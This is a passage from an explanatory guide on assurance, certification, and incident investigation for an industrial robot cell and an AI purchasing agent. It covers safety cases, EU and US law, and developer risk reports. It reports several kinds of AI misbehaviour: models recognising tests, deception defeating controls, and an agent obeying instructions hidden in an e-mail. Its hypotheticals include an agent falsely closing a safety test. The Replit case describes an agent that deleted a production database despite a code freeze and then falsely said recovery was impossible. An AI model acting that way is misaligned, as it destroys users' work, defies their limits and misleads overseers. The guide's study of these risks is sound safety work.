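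The claim that System B cannot close a light-curtain check is true, and the agent passes every test of it. But the agent's database account can still change maintenance dates. If the agent moves the check to next year, the reminder disappears from the technician's list, just as if the agent had closed the check. The integrator could answer this defeater by blocking changes to the dates of safety checks and testing the block. Otherwise, the plant would have to accept the remaining risk openly. Either way, the defeater stays on record so later reviewers can see how the integrator dealt with it.

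Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. An agent that makes 10 serious errors a year has a 98 per cent chance of completing 100 test tasks without one. An agent that makes 100 a year still has an 82 per cent chance, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. With 3,000 tasks, the chances fall to 55 per cent and 0.2 per cent, so a clean result is much stronger evidence of the lower error rate.

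Their standard for accepting a conclusion is that it must be "indefeasible", which means that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement. The argument about System A's stopping distance might come close to this standard, but the one about System B's error rate almost certainly can't, because it is easy to imagine a new kind of request that the agent handles badly. Looking for defeaters is still worthwhile for System B, because it can reveal problems like the postponed check before anyone gets hurt.

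### The BIG argument

Assurance 2.0 is a way to test an argument, but it does not define what the whole argument should cover. Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, propose a structure called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) for both narrow and general-purpose AI. It balances safety against other values such as privacy, integrates social and technical questions, and is grounded in established safety engineering. The structure has four linked parts.

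The **ethics argument** is at the top. It must show that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. In particular, no group should bear risk without benefit. With System B, the plant saves money, but a supplier may lose money making parts for a mistaken order. The integrator could address this by having the plant pay for such mistakes.

The **system argument** covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. It must show that the system stays safe both within its intended operating conditions and when it leaves them. This argument includes the spending limits and the technicians' procedures.

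The **purpose-specific model argument** covers AI trained for one job. The York researchers give the example of a model that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made them in 3 per cent. The researchers added a penalty for large changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent. They could link the hazard to a specific change in training because they knew what the model was for.

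The **general-purpose model argument** has to work without that knowledge. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. For System B, the model's developer would write most of this argument, and the integrator and the plant would write the system argument.

The structure makes it harder to overlook a whole category of risk, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet been independently scrutinized, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems.

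### Common gaps and the tender example

The January 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues adds reusable templates and a review of 112 studies. It identifies three common shortcomings. Many safety cases compare a system with an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one is. Many do not specify how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence must be. At most about 10 per cent of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment.

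The paper offers four patterns for recurring problems: finding new hazards through testing, comparing systems when there is no correct answer, keeping a case valid through updates, and choosing between several risk thresholds. Its example of the second is a government system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. No bid has a known correct score, so the researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one on 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency between two human reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent. Between a human and the AI it averaged 2.8 per cent, below a preset limit of 5 per cent. They concluded that the new process was at least as reliable as the old one.

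The result is useful but supports a narrower conclusion. A gap of 0.2 percentage points over 200 bids is less than half a bid, so the two arrangements performed about equally. Agreement also doesn't show that a score is right, because a person and a model may both favour a well-written bid from a poor supplier.

The plant could compare System B with its human buyer in a similar way, but it would first have to find out how many serious errors the buyer makes. It should also compare each kind of error separately, since a false safety message matters far more than a wrong bearing.

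### What developers have published

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to publish documents of this kind, mostly about catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act on aims their developer did not intend. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

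Anthropic published its first regular risk report in February 2026 and another in August. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows an argument much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning harmful aims and behaviour in a model. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company does not know about. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on Claim 3, a claim about the model itself that resembles the weakest part of System B's case. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

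Anthropic also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article also describes a safeguard failure that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting meant for internal use turned off a filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, along with the logging that might have revealed the problem. A later review found no evidence of misuse. Limits in code are usually easier to justify than trust in a model, but this failure shows that they need independent checks too.

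OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an aspiration and sets out early guidelines for technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Earlier in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

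Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases, to show that the number of incidents will stay below a set level. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, object that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest instead counting how often a safeguard has to act. A limit on that count could make sense if several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone came to harm.

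### Criticisms and replies

A safety case can turn into paperwork that persuades people without making anything safer. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this danger. They also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible.

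Independent review is one response. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, an early proposal from 2024, recommended that governments support an ecosystem of third parties to do this work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Such reviews are not yet routine. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the power to request them to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used that power for the August report.

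Another criticism is that nobody can reliably put a number on confidence in a whole case. Suppose System B's integrator is 95 per cent confident in each of its five claims. In the worst case, the doubts add up to 25 per cent, leaving only 75 per cent confidence that all five are true. The 95 per cent may also be a guess, especially for the claim about false messages. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that testing a model without understanding how it works gives very low confidence.

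Their best reply is to change the design so that the argument depends less on probabilities. They give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because the core does not contain enough of the necessary material. This argument is much more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The fixed templates would similarly make the argument for System B depend less on probabilities, but they would also make the agent less flexible.

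The most serious objection for the plant is that a developer's safety case for a model provides little evidence about any particular use of it. McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety and work on its use "downstream" safety. One of them advised on an electric car motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, US aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

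Separate but linked safety cases are a reasonable answer. Habli and colleagues argue that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever a model is used, and the developer is best placed to look for them. The integrator and the plant can then write the safety case for ordering parts and scheduling maintenance. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to share their safety evidence with the firms that build applications, and to give those firms ways to connect outside checks.

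This works only if the developer's evidence includes the facts the plant needs. A developer writing a report on catastrophic risk has little reason to cover how often a model confuses similar part numbers. If the developer has not measured this error rate, System B's integrator will have to.

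## Certification and legal approval

Even with a good safety case, System A's integrator must complete a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for confirming that a product meets the rules, before selling the cell in the European Union. A 2006 directive sets the rules for machines until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The basic procedure stays much the same, but the regulation adds requirements for machines that learn.

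### The European route for System A

The integrator counts as the manufacturer because it builds the cell and sells it under its own name. If the plant built a cell for its own use, the plant would be the manufacturer and would have the same duties. The steps are:

1. **Risk assessment.** The integrator determines the cell's limits and hazards, much as under ISO 12100, and works out which of the law's essential health and safety requirements apply.
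2. **Design.** The integrator removes or reduces the hazards, usually by following harmonised standards.
3. **Technical file.** The integrator collects the evidence and keeps it for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.
4. **Declaration of conformity.** The integrator states that the cell meets the requirements, and takes legal responsibility for that.
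5. **CE mark.** The integrator puts the mark on the cell before selling it.

The essential requirements are broad. One is that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but it does not specify how reliable a light curtain has to be. Harmonised standards supply that detail. If the integrator follows one whose reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that the cell meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The standards are voluntary, but an integrator who stops the arm another way must prove in the technical file that the method meets the essential requirements.

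The type of product determines whether an outside body must examine it. The EU calls these bodies "notified bodies" because national governments assess them and notify the European Commission of their names. Under the new Regulation, the parts of System A would fall into different categories.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm sold on its own | Partly completed machinery | The maker, who supplies assembly instructions and a "declaration of incorporation" |
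| Light curtain | Device that detects people | The maker, if harmonised standards for such devices cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety controller | Logic unit for safety functions | The same as for the light curtain |
| Learning system that decides when to stop the arm | Safety component with self-evolving behaviour | Always a notified body |
| Complete fenced cell | Not on the list of higher-risk machinery | The integrator |

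The CE mark on System A is therefore the integrator's own statement. No government office or laboratory has to inspect the finished cell before the plant switches it on.

When a notified body takes part, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures. The body can examine the design of one type of product, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. It can approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. Or it can examine a single unit, which would probably suit a cell built for one factory.

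### Safety components that learn

From January 2027, a notified body must examine any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The maker cannot avoid this by following a harmonised standard. The rule also covers safety systems of this kind that are built into a machine. But if the integrator buys a component that a notified body has already examined, the machine does not need another examination just because it contains that component.

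The European Union explains in the Regulation's preamble that these systems may make harm more likely and more severe because they depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously. The rule does not apply to software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions, such as System A's safety controller, which has 16 input combinations.

A camera model is harder to classify. Suppose the plant removes the fence and uses a neural network to detect people near the arm. The network learned from images during development, but its maker then froze it, so it does not change in use. The term "self-evolving" can be read narrowly to exclude this network. A broader reading could include it, because nobody programmed its responses and it is as opaque as a model that keeps learning. The choice of reading may not matter much, because the camera is also a device that detects people. Its maker will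 need a notified body anyway, unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements for a learned detector.

The European Union also requires a self-evolving machine's control system to keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", which is close to the "safe envelope" in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The machine must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning. It must be able to record its safety-related decisions, and the records must cover the past year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

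Another new requirement that could affect System B is that connecting a device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If the plant wanted its agent to adjust the robot's settings, System A's integrator would have to design the cell so that a bad adjustment could not disable the light curtain.

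### The American contrast

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. OSHA mainly regulates the workplace, so the duties it enforces fall on the employer that uses the robot. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on this general duty and on its rules for matters such as machine guards and lockout.

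Committees of manufacturers, users and other experts set out the technical detail in consensus standards. The main one for industrial robots, R15.06, is voluntary, but an OSHA inspector can use a consensus standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. This gives a standard some legal weight, though less than a presumption of conformity gives one in Europe.

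OSHA also recognises certain private laboratories to test and certify particular kinds of equipment, much of it electrical. The plant might need a laboratory's approval for an electrical panel in System A, but that approval would not show that the fence is in the right place.

In Europe, the integrator must finish the legal procedure before selling the cell. In the United States, the regulator holds mainly the employer responsible for a missing guard, even if the integrator left it out. Contracts can move much of the work back to the integrator, and a buyer may refuse to pay until the cell meets R15.06.

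### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

System B has no moving parts, so machinery law does not cover it. The main European law that covers it is the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The European Commission's public summary, *AI Act*, describes four risk levels, from banned practices such as social scoring to systems with little or no risk. Most of the detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

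The **product route** covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. The Commission cites AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

The listed-use route depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The list includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. A provider can still treat a listed system as lower-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, but must document that assessment and register the system.

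Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which apply whatever anyone builds with the model. They must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

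These duties require a developer to do certain work and share certain information. Fulfilling all of them does not show that the developer's model is safe for a specific task, such as ordering bearings.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready.

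| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The legal text, which is the better authority, gives later dates. The Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

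Standards have been slow to arrive. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

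#### Moving machinery out of the direct regime

The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

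The case for the change is that two laws would otherwise govern the same machine. If System A had a learning safety system, its integrator might have to show under both laws that the safety system was reliable, documented and secure. About 98 per cent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union, and many would struggle to follow two sets of standards. A single set of rules written for machines could also be more precise about matters such as stopping distances.

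Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objections. They describe a forklift truck whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but these standards can't create protections that the law does not contain.

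The worry about a two-year gap is less convincing than the worry about what the new rules will contain. Under the new timetable, the AI Act's rules for products would not have applied until 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed under them. The Machinery Regulation also has some protections of its own from January 2027, including compulsory outside examination of safety components that learn. But it lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data and quality management, and the unions are right that these now depend on a text nobody has seen. The Parliament or the Council could also reject a draft, leaving the Commission less time to write another.

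Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" any further. The amended definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation. But it still includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the forklift's braking system should qualify.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. This slightly understates the effect of the machinery provisions, which change where the rules come from, but it describes the new dates well.

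### Classifying System B

System B is probably not high-risk under the AI Act if it stays within the draft domain from its hazard analysis. It reorders listed parts and schedules maintenance, and neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The product route does not seem to apply either, because the agent is separate from the robot cell and can't close light-curtain checks.

A small change in how the agent schedules work could put it on the list, which includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that gives a job to whichever technician is free on Tuesday is probably not on the list, but one that analyses past repairs and gives urgent jobs to the technicians it rates as fastest probably is.

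Unlike a robot cell, a general-purpose agent can perhaps enter a new legal category without any change to its software. A planner would only have to type, "Give the difficult repairs to our most reliable people." The integrator should therefore rule out this use in the instructions and, if possible, prevent the agent from accessing technicians' performance records.

The table lists the main duties in each case. The integrator is the "provider" of the agent under the AI Act, and the developer is the provider of the model inside it.

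| Party | System B within its draft domain | Extra duties if it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model and tell the integrator about its capabilities and limits | Agree in writing what information and technical access the integrator will get |
| Integrator | Make sure suppliers' staff know they are dealing with AI; mark generated text so that software can recognise it; support staff training in AI | Manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, run a quality system and assess conformity |
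| Plant (deployer) | Support staff training in AI | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using it |

If the plant turns a lower-risk agent into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose, the plant becomes the provider and takes on the integrator's duties. The European Union now requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, technical access and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This could give the plant some of the evidence that developers' reports on catastrophic risk leave out. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a careful integrator will include that statement in every contract. It is unclear whether a single request from a planner would count as changing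 the agent's purpose.

Even for a high-risk version of System B, the integrator would normally assess its own agent, sign a declaration and add a CE mark, without involving a notified body. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require one.

An integrator that first sells a high-risk type of agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it may be of little use for System B if its developer replaces the model every three months and authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

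The Commission's AI Office usually supervises the agent if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the agent. If a separate integrator built the agent, a national authority supervises it. The plant could therefore buy two similar agents that different regulators supervise.

### Why there is no certificate for "an agent"

Neither System A as a whole nor the purchasing agent needs an outside certificate. Detailed standards support the integrator's declaration for System A, but no published harmonised standard specifies how often a purchasing agent may order the wrong part, or how to test it.

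A certificate also has to identify what the certifier examined. When a notified body approves a type of light curtain, the certificate can cover thousands of identical units. A general-purpose agent changes with every new model, prompt or tool, so a certificate issued for its brand name would cover many different systems over a few years.

The stated use is just as important. European law defines a machine partly by its "specific application", and whether a system falls under one of the AI Act's listed uses depends on the purpose its provider intends. A description such as "carries out office tasks" would be of little use to a certifier or a hazard analyst.

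The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for notified bodies. The codes describe what a notified body is competent to assess, and they do not create a certificate for agents. The agentic code is used together with another code for a type of product or biometric system, so a body could use it when assessing, say, a medical device that contains an agent. The list has no code for agents that make purchases.

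A laboratory could still certify a narrow agent. For example, it could take one version of System B that can buy only forty listed parts and check its €500 limit, its database permissions and its results on a large sample of orders. The findings would be useful to the plant, at least until the model changed.

### What the substitutes attest

Several kinds of certificate, code and outside review are available for AI, and they are easy to confuse because they cover different things.

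**Management-system certificates** cover how an organisation is run. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether a company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. System B's integrator could hold this certificate while its agent orders a wrong bearing every week, provided the company records the errors and follows its procedures for handling them. The European standard of October 2026 also covers management, so it has the same limitation. Good management probably makes good products more likely, but the plant still needs test results for the agent.

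**The EU code of practice** is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the code's commitments requires developers to assign four responsibilities for serious risks within the company: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about them. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, which safety teams need for testing. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can do that.

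NIST's work on agents may eventually give certifiers standards to test against. In 2026 NIST began an initiative to encourage voluntary standards for agents, especially for security, identity and interoperability. An identity standard could let a supplier confirm that an order really came from the plant's agent, but it would not show that the agent had chosen the right bearing. NIST does not approve individual agents for sale.

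**Private agent standards** come closest to a product certificate. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability, among other subjects. An outside auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail. For System B, this could reveal that the agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's e-mail, which an audit of company policies would miss. The certificate shows that an agent and the controls around it met a private organisation's criteria when the auditor examined them. It has no special status under the AI Act. The company behind AIUC-1 also works on insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to care about real losses but also a commercial interest in seeing its standard widely used. (Some proposals would limit the liability of certified firms, which would make the quality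 of such certificates much more important.)

The plant should ask for the audit report as well as the certificate, because it needs to know which model the auditor tested, which tools the agent had, and what counted as a failure. If the auditor tested a customer-service agent with no purchasing account, the plant can learn little about System B from the results.

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies can examine things that customers cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

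An evaluator who works inside an AI company has access similar to a bank examiner's, and can ask why a test was dropped or compare a public report with internal results. But METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it evaluates, whereas bank examiners get their powers from the law and banks can't refuse to be examined.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

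Both arrangements show outsiders more about how a developer handles risk than a certificate would, but neither results in a pass or fail for System B. A delay could also matter to the plant, because a report that comes out three months late may describe a model the agent no longer uses.

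## Updates, monitoring and accident investigation

A certificate or declaration of conformity describes a system as it was when someone examined it. System A may run for ten years or more after its integrator signs the declaration. In that time people will repair it, adjust it and perhaps have it stack new types of boxes. The approval stays meaningful only if the plant controls these changes and checks regularly for any that nobody recorded.

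### Keeping System A as approved

The Monday check with the test rod shows whether the light curtain still stops the arm. A technician should also measure the stopping time, perhaps once a year, because a worn brake can make the arm take longer to stop and use up the safety margin even when the curtain works.

The integrator can lock the safety controller's program with a password that only two named people know. Many safety controllers also calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The technician compares the checksum on the display with the one in the technical file, which takes less than a minute.

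Deliberate changes go through change control, in which a competent person first works out which parts of the hazard analysis the change affects, and someone repeats the relevant tests afterwards. Suppose the plant wants to stack 20-kilogram cartons instead of 15-kilogram ones, and the heavier load raises the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.42 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres a second would then cover 84 centimetres before the arm stopped, but the curtain is only 80 centimetres from the arm's reach. The same curtain would no longer protect the operator unless the plant slowed the arm or moved the curtain back.

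The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require extra protection, either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

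Replacing a light curtain with an identical one would not count as a substantial modification, and slowing the arm for heavier cartons probably wouldn't either. Replacing the fence with laser scanners almost certainly would. If the plant's own engineers made that change, the plant would take on the manufacturer's duties.

### What can change in System B

System B can change without anyone at the plant touching it.

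| What changes | Who or what changes it | Example | How the plant could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | Developer | The same product name now leads to a newer model that picks substitutes more readily | Record the exact version with every task |
| Instructions | Integrator | A new line, written for another customer, tells the agent to close finished jobs promptly | Compare the full instructions with the approved copy |
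| Memory | The agent | After one good result, it stores a note that a supplier's substitutes always fit | Have a person review the stored notes each month |
| Tools | Tool supplier | An ordering site starts selling filters in boxes of ten, so an order for 3 brings 30 | Run test orders with known totals |
| Websites | Suppliers and strangers | A supplier's page now lists two similar bearings in a different order | Save a copy of each page the agent reads |

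Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. But System B is probably not high-risk while it stays within its draft domain, so no rule requires a new assessment when its model changes. The plant has to get the integrator to commit to one in the contract.

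### A procedure for updates

The integrator should start by keeping System B on a dated version of the model, which developers often offer alongside a general name that points to the newest version. The integrator can also fix the versions of the instructions and the agent's own tool software. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so the contract should also require enough notice to test a replacement.

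Each new version then goes through the same test tasks as the old one. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. In a quick test of 300 tasks, the new version has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one serious error, but the old version has a 26 per cent chance too, so one error is weak evidence that the update made the agent worse. In 3,000 tasks, the integrator would expect about 15 errors instead of 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The integrator should replace some of the tasks each time, because repeated adjustments may otherwise improve the agent's test results without improving its work.

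A staged release at first gives the new version only a small share of the real work. With 5 per cent of System B's tasks, the new version would do about seven a day, or 96 in two weeks. Even at the higher error rate, it would have a 62 per cent chance of making no serious error in that time. A staged release therefore limits the damage from a bad update but is a poor way to measure rare errors.

Alarms should cover events that ordinary software can count. If the spending program usually blocks two orders a week and then blocks 20 in one morning, it should suspend the agent's purchasing account and alert the buyer. Cancelled orders, failed tool calls and changes to maintenance dates are also worth counting.

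The plant also needs a way to stop the agent that does not rely on the agent obeying a message to stop. Someone must be able to block its accounts, hand its unfinished tasks to a person, and go back to the previous version. To undo the agent's work, the plant can cancel orders and restore the database from a backup, but it should practise the restoration before it needs it. These steps cannot undo what a technician has already done in response to a false message.

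### Two kinds of investigation

Suppose a forgotten wire bypasses the light curtain, as in the hazard analysis, and the robot arm injures an operator's hand. The investigator opens the cabinet, finds the wire and photographs it. With nobody near the cell, they break the beams with a test rod, and the arm keeps moving. They remove the wire and repeat the test, and the arm stops. This is strong evidence of the physical cause, and another engineer could repeat both tests the next day.

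Nobody tested the curtain after the repair, and the wire does not explain why. The maintenance database shows that the agent's account closed the test just after noon, so the investigator now has to examine System B.

Running the agent again may not reproduce the entry. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the database, the suppliers' websites and the model may all have changed since. Suppose that, given the technician's original note, the agent wrongly closes the test in one of every 50 runs. Ten runs would have an 82 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong, while 200 runs would be expected to produce about four false entries. The investigator could then change the note to "Repair finished, curtain not tested" and do another 200 runs. If no false entry appeared, the wording probably mattered, since there would be less than a 2 per cent chance of that result if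 it made no difference.

Such an experiment is possible only if the right records exist:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the full instructions, the planner's request and everything in the agent's memory at the time
- every e-mail, web page and database entry the agent received, as it appeared then
- every tool call, with its time, contents and result
- the permissions that the agent's accounts had
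- any human approval, and what the person saw before giving it
- the physical outcome, such as the part that arrived or the state of the light curtain

An investigator needs the agent's inputs to tell whether the model misread a clear note or the note was ambiguous. They also need its permissions to tell whether the integrator's limit failed or somebody had removed it. Which company is likely to be responsible depends on the cause.

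The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. Cost is a weak excuse for not keeping them, because at one megabyte per task a year's work would fill only 50 gigabytes. They also need to last. The six months for which the AI Act makes deployers of high-risk systems keep logs may be too short if the wrong bearing fails after a year. For machinery, the European Union will require a log of safety software versions covering five years after each upload. (A court may later order a company to disclose such records.)

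### Who has to report an incident

Reporting duties depend on the kind of harm and the kind of system.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal workplace rules | Employer, to OSHA | A work-related death | 8 hours |
| US federal workplace rules | Employer, to OSHA | A hospital admission for treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to a national authority | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
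| AI Act, most capable models | Developer, to the AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Under the law, critical safety incidents include injuries caused by theft of a model or loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

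If the operator in the example lost a finger in an American plant, the employer would have to report the amputation within 24 hours. The agent's part in the injury would probably not trigger a second report, because SB 53 is aimed at model developers and much larger dangers, and a wrong database entry hardly counts as loss of control. In Europe, the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems would not cover System B within its draft domain. None of these rules would require anyone to report an order for 300 unnecessary filters, so regulators will learn little about an agent's everyday mistakes from mandatory reports.

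The AI Act's reporting deadlines also depend partly on what the provider can work out. A provider must report a serious incident once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation before informing the authorities. For a robot, this is like leaving the bypass wire in place. An integrator that updated System B's model immediately after an accident could destroy evidence, just as removing the wire could.

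### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He used a coding agent from Replit that writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live production database after nine days of work. The database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

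Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent falsely wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025), so the lasting harm was mainly disruption and lost time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation "to determine exactly what happened". According to SaaStr's account, the main weakness was that development and production used the same database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no database permission enforced it.

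Replit soon announced separate databases, easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to its current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a real code freeze.

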